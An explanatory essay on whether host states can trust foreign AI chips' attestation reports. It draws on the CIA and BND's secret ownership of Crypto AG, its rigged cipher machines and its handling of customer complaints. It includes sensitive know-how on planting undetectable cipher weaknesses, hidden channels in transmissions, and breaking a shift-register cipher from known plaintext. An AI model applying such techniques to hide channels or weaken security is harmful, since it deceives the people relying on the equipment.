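# Crypto AG, the 5G equipment bans and distrust of foreign-controlled hardware

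## What a buyer of foreign hardware has to take on trust

A government that buys computing or communications equipment from abroad usually knows less about its inner workings than the company that designed it, and that company answers to another government. This problem is old in cryptography and telecommunications, and it now extends to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Suppose a state hosts foreign AI chips in a data centre on its territory, and the chips regularly send signed reports abroad to show, for instance, that they run only permitted software. The exporting government promises that the reports reveal nothing else, but the host state might doubt that promise.

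The *host state* is the state where the foreign-made equipment runs, and the *exporter state* is the one whose government can direct or compel the equipment's maker. The *vendor* designs and sells the equipment, and the *verifier* receives and checks the chips' reports. The host fears a *backdoor*, which is a deliberate, undisclosed way for someone other than the owner to read from or control a device. An accidental flaw can let an intruder in just as well, but it is not a backdoor because nobody planted it. A reporting function described in the manual is not a backdoor either, even if the buyer dislikes it.

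Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to governments around the world while the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned it. The agencies weakened many of the machines and read messages that the buyers thought safe. Decades later, many governments shut the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G mobile networks. They did this largely because Beijing could direct the two companies, and without public proof of a backdoor.

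American export policy has made trust in hardware a practical concern for buyers of AI chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. Policymakers in Washington therefore want a way to check on chips after they leave the country. On 30 November 2026 the American chip designer NVIDIA announced wider export-control programmes (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, NVIDIA will require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

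### What a hidden function could do

Whoever controlled a hidden function in a chip could use it to copy prompts, files or model weights. They could also track where the chip is, how busy it is and what sort of model it trains, or switch the equipment off. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from August 2025, denies all of this in its title and likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

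A host would notice a kill switch the first time anyone used it, but hardware can read and report data for years unnoticed. A promise about what reports reveal concerns this second risk, so this section focuses on it. The amount of data to be sent varies greatly. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a location fits into a few bytes. A channel far too narrow for the weights may be ample for a location or an encryption key. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes and could decrypt a great deal of traffic that the exporter state has already intercepted elsewhere.

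### How a chip attests

*Attestation* is a signed report in which a chip states facts about its identity, software or activity to a party elsewhere. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that develops internet standards. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on one AI accelerator, NVIDIA's H100, partly by intercepting the software that operates the chip. The procedure runs like this:

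1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Each chip has its own key, and nobody can alter it later. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its software. To measure a component is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length that comes out differently if even one bit of the component changes. The chip combines its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key, which it uses for signing reports.
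3. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number that it has never used before. The chip has to put the nonce in its report, which stops anyone from passing off last week's report as today's.
4. The chip signs the report and returns it. On the H100 the report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, along with data that identify the driver and firmware versions.
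5. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of five certificates that ends in NVIDIA's own root certificate. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them, then compares the hashes with a list of expected values, which NVIDIA also supplies.

If *c*₁ to *c*₆₄ are the measured components, *H* is the hash function and *n* is the nonce, the chip sends the message *M* = (*H*(*c*₁), …, *H*(*c*₆₄), *n*) and a signature on *M*. The verifier accepts if the signature is valid, *n* is the number it sent, and every hash matches an allowed value.

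All of this protects the verifier against the chip's owner. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract or modify the keys, because the owner could then forge reports. The verifier trusts the manufacturer. This makes sense for a bank deciding whether to accept a connection from a customer's laptop, but a host state is in the position of the laptop's owner. The state can learn from a valid report that a key certified by the vendor signed a set of hashes approved by the vendor, but not what the approved software does.

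Birkholz and colleagues warn that ordinary reports also reveal a great deal about a device's internal state and potentially about its users. NVIDIA runs a cloud service that acts as verifier for its own chips, and according to the privacy notice, the company collects IP addresses and each chip's unique identity.

### Proving a property and nothing more

*Privacy-preserving attestation* is designed to prove a stated property of a workload while revealing nothing else about it. It draws on an older idea, property-based attestation, which Imamura (2026) discusses at length in *Attestable Audit*. In 2004 the computer scientists Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble pointed out that a hash only identifies a program. A verifier who receives the hash of a secret program knows that a program with that hash is running, but not whether it has a backdoor. The verifier wants to know whether the program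 has a particular property. In the version that *PAL*M* (2026) describes, a trusted authority supplies the measurements that correspond to the property, and the verifier checks the chip's report against them.

Suppose a verifier wants to check that the software is on an approved list. In an ordinary report, the chip sends the software's hash and the verifier looks it up. A privacy-preserving report moves the lookup to the host's side of the border and sends only the answer. If *L* is the list of approved hashes and *s* is the software, the report contains the claim that *H*(*s*) is in *L* but doesn't disclose which entry it is. How much this hides depends on the list. A list with one entry hides nothing, while a list of 500 equally likely entries leaves the verifier with about nine bits of uncertainty about what the host is running.

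One way to make the assertion believable is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. Imamura finds such proofs impractical for heavy jobs, because they take more computation as the thing to prove gets more complex. His alternative uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot look into. The check runs inside the region, and the hardware signs the result. In his prototype, a sealed region on an Intel processor ran a security scanner over a Python program and signed the result together with the program's hash, so that an outsider could read the result without seeing the code.

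The design assumes that the chip vendor's hardware and certificates are trustworthy. That is reasonable for Imamura's purposes, since the suspect in his scenario is a software developer. But a host state suspects the chip vendor, or the government behind it, so the design assumes what the host needs to verify. Imamura also cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from current processors with equipment costing less than a thousand dollars. An exporter worried about forged reports will want chips that are harder to open, which will also make them harder for the host to inspect.

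Researchers who want to use chips to verify arms-control-style agreements have recognized this problem of trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) envisages chips that sign certificates about how a model was trained, for a foreign verifier to check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with its own processor for such tasks, and argues that all parties could trust the devices only if they were fully open source and auditable. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attestation on AI accelerators still needs research and development before it is good enough for governance. Gu and colleagues found that most of NVIDIA's confidential-computing system was closed to outsiders.

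### A data centre with 1,000 accelerators

Suppose a health ministry in the host state processes patient records on 1,000 accelerators. The vendor and the verifier are both in the exporter state. Once a day the verifier sends every chip a fresh nonce, and every chip returns a signed report whose only stated content is a yes or no on whether the chip's software is on the approved list. Together the chips send 365,000 reports a year.

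The example presents the exporter more favourably than current practice warrants. Fleet Intelligence also runs its integrity checks daily or on demand. NVIDIA says a program on each server collects signed evidence from the chip and sends it to NVIDIA's verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. But the same program also streams readings such as power, temperature and utilisation to NVIDIA's cloud. It is also plausible that the verifier would be in the exporter state. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines location verification, which is any method an outside party uses to confirm roughly where a chip is. The report favours timing signals between chips and trusted servers, and recommends that a third party certified by the US export-control bureau operate those servers.

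The ministry's engineers control the building and its network, so they can record and count the reports themselves. They can also check the signatures with the vendor's public certificates. If the vendor publishes the source code of its reporting program, as NVIDIA does, they can read that too. But none of these checks covers the firmware and circuits that produce the report.

Now suppose that patient data, or a key that unlocks it, does get to the exporter state by way of the chips. It must travel either inside the reports or by some other route, so the ministry needs an assurance about each. Such assurances come from studying a design or a few samples. They cover the machines in the building only if those machines are the same, and they cover next year only if nothing changes. The ministry therefore has to believe four claims:

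1. The report contains only what is specified.
2. Nothing else leaves the chip.
3. Every delivered chip matches the design that the vendor showed.
4. No later update or government order changes any of this.

A yes or no on claim 1 takes one bit, but the message that carries it also includes a nonce, a signature and certificates, and runs to hundreds of bytes or more. The host has to trust that the chip hides nothing in the rest of the message.

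Claim 2 is wider, because an accelerator constantly exchanges data with its server and with other accelerators, and some of that traffic leaves the building for ordinary reasons such as maintenance. Outsiders also struggle to learn what every part of the chip does. Gu and colleagues scanned the 16-megabyte space through which a server reaches an H100's control registers, reading four bytes at a time. With the chip's protected mode switched on, 1,042 fields still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA publishes no documentation of what each register does, and the researchers asked it to explain why these fields stay exposed. The results are not evidence of a backdoor, but they give an idea of how much a skilled examiner may have to leave unexplained.

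Claim 3 is hard to check because an exporter would need to alter only one chip, provided it was in the right rack. A ministry that took apart 50 of its 1,000 accelerators at random would have a 5 per cent chance of picking the altered one, and would probably destroy 50 expensive chips in the process. Attestation doesn't solve this problem, because each layer of a device measures the layer above it and nothing measures the lowest layer. Birkholz and colleagues note that claims about the lowest layer typically rest on the word of an endorser, usually the manufacturer.

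Claim 4 extends furthest into the future. On the H100, firmware for the chip's control processor arrives with new driver releases, and the chip accepts it if NVIDIA has signed it. A cautious host might try to freeze the version it had examined. That may fail because, as Imamura describes, vendors respond to security flaws by revoking the affected version, and attestations issued under it no longer pass. Whoever controls revocation can therefore pressure a host to install an update.

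Terms of use can also change. NVIDIA first presented its fleet software as optional, under the headline *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, and stressed that the software could read but not modify a chip's configuration. Neoclouds outside the United States are now losing that choice. Congress may go further, and a vendor would have to obey a new law even if it had made sincere promises about its reports. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of that bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad, though on-site audits could satisfy the requirement. Faisal reports that, as of 4 December, the bill was set to join the annual defence package.

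The ministry needs all four claims to be true. If it gave each a 90 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. But the claims are hardly independent, because the same company and the same government are behind each of them. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere between 60 and 90 per cent.

An exporter's promise does little to raise these odds. By Bayes' rule, the host should multiply its prior odds that the exporter is honest by the ratio of the probability that an honest exporter would make the promise to the probability that a dishonest one would. Both would make it, so the ratio is close to one. A valid signature is also weak evidence, because a chip with a backdoor can produce one as easily as a chip without a backdoor. To change the host's opinion, the exporter has to offer something that would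 be difficult or expensive to offer if any of the four claims were false.

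## How Crypto AG's machines were weakened and its owners hidden

The CIA and the BND read messages sent with Crypto AG's cipher machines because they controlled how the machines scrambled them. They could do this even though the governments that bought the machines were in some ways better placed than a state that hosts foreign AI chips. The buyers' own clerks operated the machines in their own embassies and headquarters, most models had no connection to the outside world, and the seller was a private firm in a neutral country.

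Much of the story comes from two secret histories, one by the CIA and one by the BND, which journalists obtained and described in February 2020. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* carries the Washington Post's investigation in full. Crypto Museum, a Dutch museum of cipher equipment that advised the journalists, draws on the same papers in *Operation RUBICON* and gives more legal and technical detail. The agencies called the operation Thesaurus until 1987 and Rubicon after that. They called a cipher *readable* if they could break it and *unreadable* otherwise.

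### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War, when the US Army adopted his portable M-209 cipher machine and an American typewriter factory built about 140,000 of them. He was a close friend of William Friedman, a leading US Army codebreaker who later became chief cryptologist of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts and decrypts foreign communications.

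After the war, American codebreakers could read most countries' secret messages, largely because so many of those countries used Hagelin's older machines. His new model, the CX-52, threatened to end this. Friedman therefore proposed that Hagelin sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved and weaker ones to everybody else, and that the United States pay him up to $700,000 for the lost business.

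Accounts differ on when the two sides agreed. The Daily Herald article describes a handshake over dinner at a Washington club in 1951. According to Crypto Museum, American officials rejected Friedman's plan that year because they distrusted Hagelin, who went ahead as though they had accepted it. The National Security Archive (2020), a research centre that publishes declassified documents, gives more weight to February 1955. In *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)*, Friedman (1955) recorded that he travelled to the company's base in Zug partly to make Hagelin a proposal that the US board for communications intelligence had authorised. These versions are compatible if Hagelin kept to an informal bargain for some years before Washington committed itself. Outsiders can check this early period better than any other because the NSA released more than 7,600 documents on Friedman's career in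 2014. Reuvers and Simons (2015), in *The Gentleman's Agreement*, used these documents, including several hundred letters between the two men, to reconstruct the arrangement.

The unwritten bargain did not always hold. The NSA would not show Hagelin its list of target countries, because the list would have revealed whom it was spying on. In 1957, with unsold CX-52s piling up, he secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries that were not supposed to have them.

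The CIA put the terms of Hagelin's licence in writing on 10 November 1960. He could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden, and an attached chart listed what other countries could buy. Crypto Museum puts his compensation at $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, while the Daily Herald article gives $855,000 plus a retainer of $70,000. Hagelin then learned that Latin America was a sensitive area. He had already sold Brazil a version of the CX-52 that is unbreakable when used correctly, and he persuaded the Brazilians to swap it for one that could be broken.

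Until the mid-1960s, the Americans mostly kept good machines away from certain buyers. Crypto AG then had to move from gears to electronics, but it had almost nobody who could design electronic circuits. The NSA offered to design the cipher. From then on, the agencies could sell a new, apparently better machine that they had designed so they could break its encryption.

By then Hagelin was in his seventies, and the CIA worried about who would own the company next. In 1967 French intelligence approached him with an offer to buy the company jointly with the Germans. The NSA was reluctant to join any purchase. According to the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon*, NSA officials thought that Crypto AG's customers were careless enough to weaken their own communications without help. The CIA expected customers to become more careful and saw more value in owning the supplier. It persuaded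 the NSA to take on a technical role, and the two agencies insisted on excluding the French. On 4 June 1970 Hagelin handed his shares to the BND, and a memorandum of 12 June gave the CIA half.

Sources disagree on the price. The Daily Herald article gives about $5.75 million, while Crypto Museum gives 25 million Swiss francs and converts this to about $7 million. The lower dollar figure is probably the better conversion, because 25 million francs was worth about $5.8 million at the exchange rate of the time, roughly 4.3 francs to the dollar. The higher figure matches 30 million francs, the top of the range German officials had discussed in 1967.

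### Who appeared to own the company

The agencies hid their ownership largely through a structure that Hagelin had set up in 1950 to reduce his taxes. A Liechtenstein entity called Anstalt Europäische Handelsgesellschaft owned Crypto AG, and a local law firm, Marxer and Goop, provided a second entity that appeared to own the first. The real owner held a document in which the firm assigned the rights, with the recipient's name left blank.

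In 1970 the BND used the German federal property administration as cover for the purchase. The administration gave the money to Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft, a trustee in Munich that is now KPMG, which used it to buy the rights from Hagelin's family foundation. The trustee then passed the blank assignment to the administration, which gave it to the BND. The BND transferred half of the holding to the CIA without telling anyone else in the chain. The company's shares were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no register listed an owner. A Swiss bank held them under the name of another German trustee.

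Each participant therefore knew only the next link, or a cover story, as Crypto Museum sets out:

| Who might have asked | Whom they would have taken for the owner |
|---|---|
| The public | A Liechtenstein entity run by a law firm |
| The law firm | The trustee in Munich |
| The trustee | The German federal property administration |
| French and Swedish intelligence | Siemens |
| The head of Motorola | Siemens, with designs from the CIA and NSA |

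The German electronics company Siemens had been the intended front and was going to buy half of Crypto AG, but it withdrew in December 1969. It agreed instead to provide technical advisers and to pose as the owner if anyone asked. The advisers made this story believable because customers and staff could see that Siemens was involved. Crypto AG paid Siemens five per cent of its sales.

Only one board member, Sture Nyberg, who ran the company day to day, knew of the CIA's involvement. The CIA and the BND set policy at their own secret meetings. According to the BND's history, its officers delivered the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park, and the law firm received its annual fee mainly for its silence.

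A buyer investigating the ownership would have had to get past several of these layers, and the people at each one had a legal or commercial reason to keep quiet. Even if the law firm or the trustee had answered honestly, the answer would have been wrong.

### How the designs reached the engineers

The new owners still had to get weak ciphers into products that Crypto AG's own staff developed. Most employees knew nothing about the arrangement, and many were skilled. When NSA officials visited the factory in August 1970, they found engineers making changes for almost any customer who asked.

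The German cipher authority (ZfCh) gave its designs to Siemens, whose advisory board presented them to Crypto AG as outside expertise. The Americans needed a different route, so in June 1974 the CIA created a consulting firm called Intercom Associates, whose consultants worked for the NSA and CIA. Crypto Museum's *Intercom Associates* describes the firm as a telephone number and some business cards. Calls went to the office of a lawyer with a security clearance, whose secretary told callers that the person they wanted had just gone out.

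The American electronics company Motorola turned the NSA's designs into working equipment. Crypto AG had been struggling to build a successor to its first electronic machine, and the partners brought in Motorola in 1974. The NSA passed its algorithm to Motorola through Intercom Associates, and Motorola programmed it into a microprocessor. The first prototypes arrived in September 1975. Minutes survive of a meeting that August between Crypto AG's managers, Nora Mackebee of the NSA and Herb Frank of the CIA. Mackebee and Frank attended as representatives of Intercom Associates, so a Crypto AG engineer reading the minutes would have taken them for ordinary contractors.

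Managers told the engineers that the outside designs were part of the consulting arrangement with Siemens. This explained where the algorithms came from, but not why they were so poor or why the company kept stopping the engineers from improving them. In 1978 Crypto AG hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who soon designed a cipher so strong that NSA officials feared they could not break it. The factory had built 50 machines with it before managers noticed. They sold the 50 to banks, which were not intelligence targets, and put a cipher the NSA could break in the rest.

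The partners decided they needed a mathematician inside the company who knew the secret. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish professor whose academic reputation discouraged others from challenging him. Every six weeks he met codebreakers from the NSA and ZfCh to work out new ciphers, then gave the blueprints to the engineers. According to the BND history, the group required that ordinary statistical tests not detect the weakness, and that anyone who did find it could mistake it for a programming or human error. Finding such a flaw would therefore not have shown that it was deliberate.

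### Ciphers that were weaker than they looked

Most of Crypto AG's machines did not transmit anything. An operator typed in a message, the machine printed the enciphered text on a strip of paper, and somebody sent that text by telegraph or radio. The NSA had to intercept it. According to the Daily Herald article, the agency weakened the cipher rather than programming the machines to give up their keys. A powerful computer could then break the intercepted text, sometimes in seconds when it might otherwise have taken months. A search for hidden transmissions would not have found this backdoor.

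The earliest method left the machine unchanged. The CX-52 had six wheels with movable pins, and their positions produced a new key number for each letter. If *p* is the letter as a number from 0 to 25 and *k* is the key number, the machine computes *c* = *k* − *p*, modulo 26. Its security depends on the sequence of key numbers not repeating. If the sequence repeats, two letters *p*₁ and *p*₂ will share the same *k*, and subtracting one enciphered letter from the other gives *c*₁ − *c*₂ = *p*₂ − *p*₁. This cancels the key and leaves the analyst with the difference between two pieces of ordinary language, which is much easier to solve.

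Six wheels with 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 positions, each advancing one place per letter, would return to their starting point only after about 2.76 billion letters, the product of the six numbers. The best CX-52s moved their wheels irregularly instead, which defeated the methods codebreakers had used on earlier models but removed the guarantee of a long cycle. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* explains that a user could easily choose settings that made the sequence repeat early. A bad manual could recommend those settings instead of warning against them.

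Friedman's notes from 1957, summarised by the National Security Archive, set out a plan for machines with three levels of security. Western-oriented countries would get the strongest, friendly neutrals such as Finland the next, and countries of doubtful loyalty, including India, Indonesia and Egypt, the weakest. Secret marks would distinguish the manuals for each group. It is less clear when the rigged manuals appeared. Friedman told Hagelin in the 1950s that he was preparing a CX-52 booklet himself, but Crypto Museum says the NSA's work on the manuals had no result until the two agencies agreed to rewrite them in 1963. Surviving copies differ, and the one the French military police received in 1963 has more advice on proper use than other customers' copies.

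The hardware also varied, so two governments could own what looked like the same model and have very different protection. Hagelin distinguished the versions by private designations that did not appear on the label. The CX-52a had irregular wheel movement, the CX-52b moved all its wheels by the same amount, and the CX-52c was weaker still because it had to work with older machines.

In the 1960s Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the NSA, went further and altered the mechanism. His version, the CX-52M, always produced a long cycle, which corrected the fault that might have worried a careful customer. But Jenks had arranged the wheel movements so that he could predict them. Crypto AG advertised the CX-52M as an improvement, and customers ordered many of them.

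Jenks then applied the same idea to electronics. The H-460, which Crypto AG released in 1970, used shift registers, circuits that turn a short key into a long stream of apparently random bits. Crypto Museum's *H-460* attributes the whole cipher design to the NSA. The machine was unreliable. The Italian Army returned the first 82 of the 280 it ordered, and Siemens had to help redesign the electronics before a second release in 1972. After Italy and Egypt complained about the cipher in 1976, the NSA supplied a stronger version that it could still break, though only with more effort. Each country got its own variant on a hand-wired circuit board, so customers could not read their neighbours' messages.

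The basic key was 25 letters long, which allows up to 26²⁵ combinations, or more than 10³⁵. That is too many for any computer to try, but a codebreaker who knows a flaw in the design does not need to try them all.

### A shift register with four cells

A shift register can produce a long, random-looking stream of bits that is easy to predict. It is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, the bits move one cell to the left. The bit that leaves the left-hand cell becomes the output, and a new bit fills the empty cell on the right. The circuit computes the new bit by adding the bits in selected cells modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0.

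Take four cells that start as 1000, and let the new bit be the sum of the two cells on the left. The first eight steps are:

| Step | Cells | Output | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0001 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 5 | 1001 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 6 | 0011 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 7 | 0110 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 8 | 1101 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 0 |

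The complete output is 100010011010111, which then repeats. Fifteen steps is the longest cycle possible with four cells, and the stream contains eight ones and seven zeros, a near-even split like one that coin tosses might produce.

To encipher a message, the sender adds this stream to it bit by bit. The message 01101100, for example, becomes 11100101. An eavesdropper may intercept the second string and be able to guess the first, perhaps because every message from that embassy opens with the same greeting. Adding the two gives 10001001, the first eight bits of the stream.

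The eavesdropper knows that the register has four cells but not which ones it adds. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be 1 if the rule includes the first, second, third or fourth cell from the left, and 0 if it does not. Each of the last four known bits must follow from the four bits before it:

- 1000 produces 1, so *a* = 1.
- 0001 produces 0, so *d* = 0.
- 0010 produces 0, so *c* = 0.
- 0100 produces 1, so *b* = 1.

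The rule is therefore to add the first two cells, so the eavesdropper can compute the rest of the stream and read the rest of the message. The equations are unusually simple because the register started at 1000, but any eight consecutive bits from it would be enough to find the rule.

An attacker can work out the rule of a register with *n* cells from 2*n* known bits. A register with 100 cells can run for about 10³⁰ steps without repeating, yet the attacker needs only 200 known bits, or 40 letters in the five-bit code that teleprinters used. A customer who checked only the length of the cycle and the balance of ones and zeros would have been reassured, even though an attacker could break the cipher by correctly guessing one sentence of a message.

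Competent designers knew this and combined several registers in more complicated ways to block the attack. Jenks needed a combination that appeared to block it but left the NSA a shortcut. The toy register shows only the principle, because the full H-460 logic is not public, and Crypto Museum is still asking for a detailed description. Published accounts also differ on the flaw. The Daily Herald article describes a stream that repeated too soon, while the museum describes one that the NSA could predict. The best evidence from outside the agencies concerns a later model, the HC-570. Juerg Spoerndli, an engineer at the company who did not know who owned it, tested the machine with Caflisch and concluded that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it.

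Outsiders have reverse-engineered a cipher of this kind from another manufacturer. In the 1980s Philips sold a pocket message terminal, the PX-1000, with an algorithm supplied by the NSA. According to Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system*, the key had 64 bits, but the museum found that only 32 of them had any effect. This reduced the number of keys to search by a factor of 2³², or more than four billion, so a search that should have taken a year would take less than a hundredth of a second.

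One Crypto AG product did give away its key. The CSE-280 was a military radio that enciphered speech and, unlike the desk machines, was designed to transmit. Each transmission began with a preamble, a burst of data that allowed the receiver to synchronise. ZfCh had designed the cipher so that anyone who knew where to look could reconstruct the entire key from this preamble. This was a *hidden channel*, a way of passing extra information inside valid, normal-looking messages. It made eavesdropping easier, but it was also visible to anyone who studied the signal. Crypto Museum's *CSE-280* recounts that the Syrian army became aware of the weakness by 1976 and that an engineer at Crypto AG removed it.

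A weakened algorithm was harder to find, but the agencies could not keep it to themselves indefinitely. They shared some of their codebreaking methods with Britain, France, Israel and several other countries. Cuba probably worked out how to read at least part of the H-460 traffic on its own from 1984, and gave its analysis to East Germany's secret police in 1988.

### What the agencies read

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, according to figures that Crypto Museum reproduces. The agencies estimated that without the operation the share would have been 29 per cent or less. By about 1980 the NSA could read 96 per cent of the traffic it intercepted from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, compared with 7 per cent from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that had refused to cooperate.

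Iran was the best single source. Crypto Museum reports that the agencies decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, between 80 and 90 per cent of the country's traffic. The Daily Herald article also gives more than 19,000, but for the whole Iran-Iraq war, from 1980 to 1988. Both rely on the CIA's history, so one of them has probably misread the period. If the Daily Herald is right, the agencies read Iranian messages at roughly an eighth of the rate Crypto Museum reports.

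All these numbers come from the people who ran the operation or their colleagues. The CIA's internal historians completed their 96-page account in 2004, and German intelligence officials compiled an oral history in 2008. The CIA's historians, who called the operation the intelligence coup of the century, had reason to show that it had been worth the money and risk. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the journalists who read the full accounts had their source's permission to publish only excerpts.

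The comparisons are less reliable than the raw counts. The NSA could observe how much it was reading, but the 29 per cent is a guess about what customers would have bought from somebody else. The 7 per cent for Gretag comes from a different set of users, who may have been more careful. Hagelin's old mechanical machines were also 82 per cent readable, although many dated from before any American interference. A customer who replaced one of these with a rigged electronic model therefore lost little security, but the agencies benefited because the customer did not buy something better.

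There are also reasons to take the histories seriously. American and German officials did not dispute their authenticity, and former company engineers described the same weak algorithms. The histories also record failures, including a large shipment to Nigeria that produced no intelligence for two years because the machines were still in their boxes. The operation's reach was limited, because the Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

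### The German exit and the end of the company

The two owners, the CIA and the BND, had always disagreed about whom to spy on. The CIA wanted to sell weakened machines to nearly everyone, including NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, and the BND objected to treating allies as targets. By the early 1990s profits had fallen, and Iran's arrest of a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, had led to awkward publicity. The BND decided the risk of exposure was too great and agreed in December 1993 to leave. The CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994 after paying about $17 million for the German half.

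The partners had agreed that Germany would continue to receive intelligence from the operation, and the CIA maintains that it honored the agreement. But a BND officer told his agency's historians that the Americans soon changed some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read messages encrypted with them.

The company declined as strong encryption became cheap and moved into software. By the mid-1990s it survived only on US government money, but it remained useful because many customers never replaced their machines. In 2018 the owners sold what was left in two parts. Managers bought the business that served the Swiss government, and Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought the brand and the international accounts.

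On 11 February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published what they had learned from the two histories. Switzerland suspended the new company's export licence and opened an inquiry. Linde told the reporters that he had never learned who the sellers were. He had heard the old allegations but dismissed them as rumours, partly because so many foreign governments were still customers and he assumed they had tested the machines.

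## How Crypto AG kept its customers through complaints and press reports

Linde's assumption was partly right. Several governments did test their Crypto AG machines, and some found weaknesses. Most of those reported the problem to the company, accepted a repair or an explanation, and kept buying.

### Complaints and repairs

Crypto Museum describes a run of complaints between 1976 and 1982:

| Year | Customer | Equipment | Response | Could the NSA still read it? |
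|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Italy, Egypt | H-460 cipher machine | New cipher from the NSA | Yes, with more computing power |
| 1976 | Syria | CSE-280 voice encryptor | An engineer's own repair | No |
| 1978 | Egypt | T-450 teleprinter encryptor | New cipher from the NSA | Yes, with more computing power |
| 1978 | Yugoslavia | MCC-314 bulk encryptor | Engineers' own repair | Unclear |
| 1979 | Argentina | HC-500 series | New cipher from the NSA | Yes, with more effort |
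| 1982 | Argentina | HC-500 series | Reassurance only | Yes |

After Egypt complained about the T-450, Dave Frasier, a mathematician at the NSA, designed a stronger replacement cipher that the agency could still break. Spoerndli, an engineer at Crypto AG, had meanwhile designed one that the NSA could not break at all. Crypto AG delivered Frasier's version after an internal fight. The Egyptians could not easily tell which cipher they had received, since either would have answered their complaint.

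The HC-500 series was a bigger problem, because the company had sold more than 1,700 machines in less than two years. The NSA had meant the cipher to last at least 20 years. After Spoerndli broke it in February 1979, Frasier designed another replacement. On the portable model, a skilled engineer had to solder in three new memory chips.

That June the Argentine navy found the same weakness and summoned Heinz Wagner, Crypto AG's chief executive, to Buenos Aires. Wagner offered the NSA's repair and the navy accepted it. But according to Crypto Museum, the Argentines really wanted to attack their neighbours' machines, and wanted the company to promise not to warn those neighbours. A government that discovered a flaw could exploit it as long as other customers did not know about it, so discoveries did not spread as they might have among buyers with a common interest.

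### Why the repairs were convincing

The NSA's repairs did what customers had asked for. With the new chips installed, an Argentine analyst could confirm that the earlier attack no longer worked, but not whether the designer knew a different one.

Suppose a repaired machine has an 80-bit key. At ten million keys a second, trying them all would take almost four billion years. But the designer has built the circuit to mix the 80 bits together and keep only 40 bits of the result. Changing any bit of the key still changes the output, so the whole key appears to matter. The designer knows there are only 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes and can try them all at the same speed in about 30 hours.

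Honest manufacturers also sell flawed ciphers and replace them when customers complain. A prompt repair therefore looked like good service.

Each repair made in response to a complaint made the agencies' work harder. By the late 1980s they were struggling to design ciphers that they could break but academic cryptographers could not. A customer with good analysts got a better machine and was probably safer from its neighbours' spying, but the agencies could usually still read its messages.

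### Widman's explanations

Doubts about the HC-500 series soon returned, and Widman, the mathematician whom the agencies had placed in the company, took over calming customers. He discussed the weaknesses openly, noted that the ciphers predated his arrival, and promised to fix them. His replacement cipher, released in 1981, withstood an advanced attack using known plaintext, but the agencies could exploit it as easily as the old one.

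When Chile threatened to switch to Datotek, another manufacturer, Widman said that Datotek would never get an export licence. He knew that the NSA would make sure of it. He also offered Chile a cipher of its own, and Chile stayed with Crypto AG.

Widman's hardest case came after the Falklands War of 1982, when Argentina learned that Britain and the United States had broken its communications. Argentina had used analogue voice scramblers from both Datotek and Crypto AG alongside its HC-500 machines. These scramblers distort speech without digitising it, and experts knew they were weak. Widman told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken a scrambler, but that the HC-500s were unbreakable. The first claim was plausible, and by making it he admitted a fault in one of his own company's products, which may have made the second claim easier to believe. According to the CIA's history, as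 quoted in the Daily Herald article, the Argentines "swallowed hard, but kept buying".

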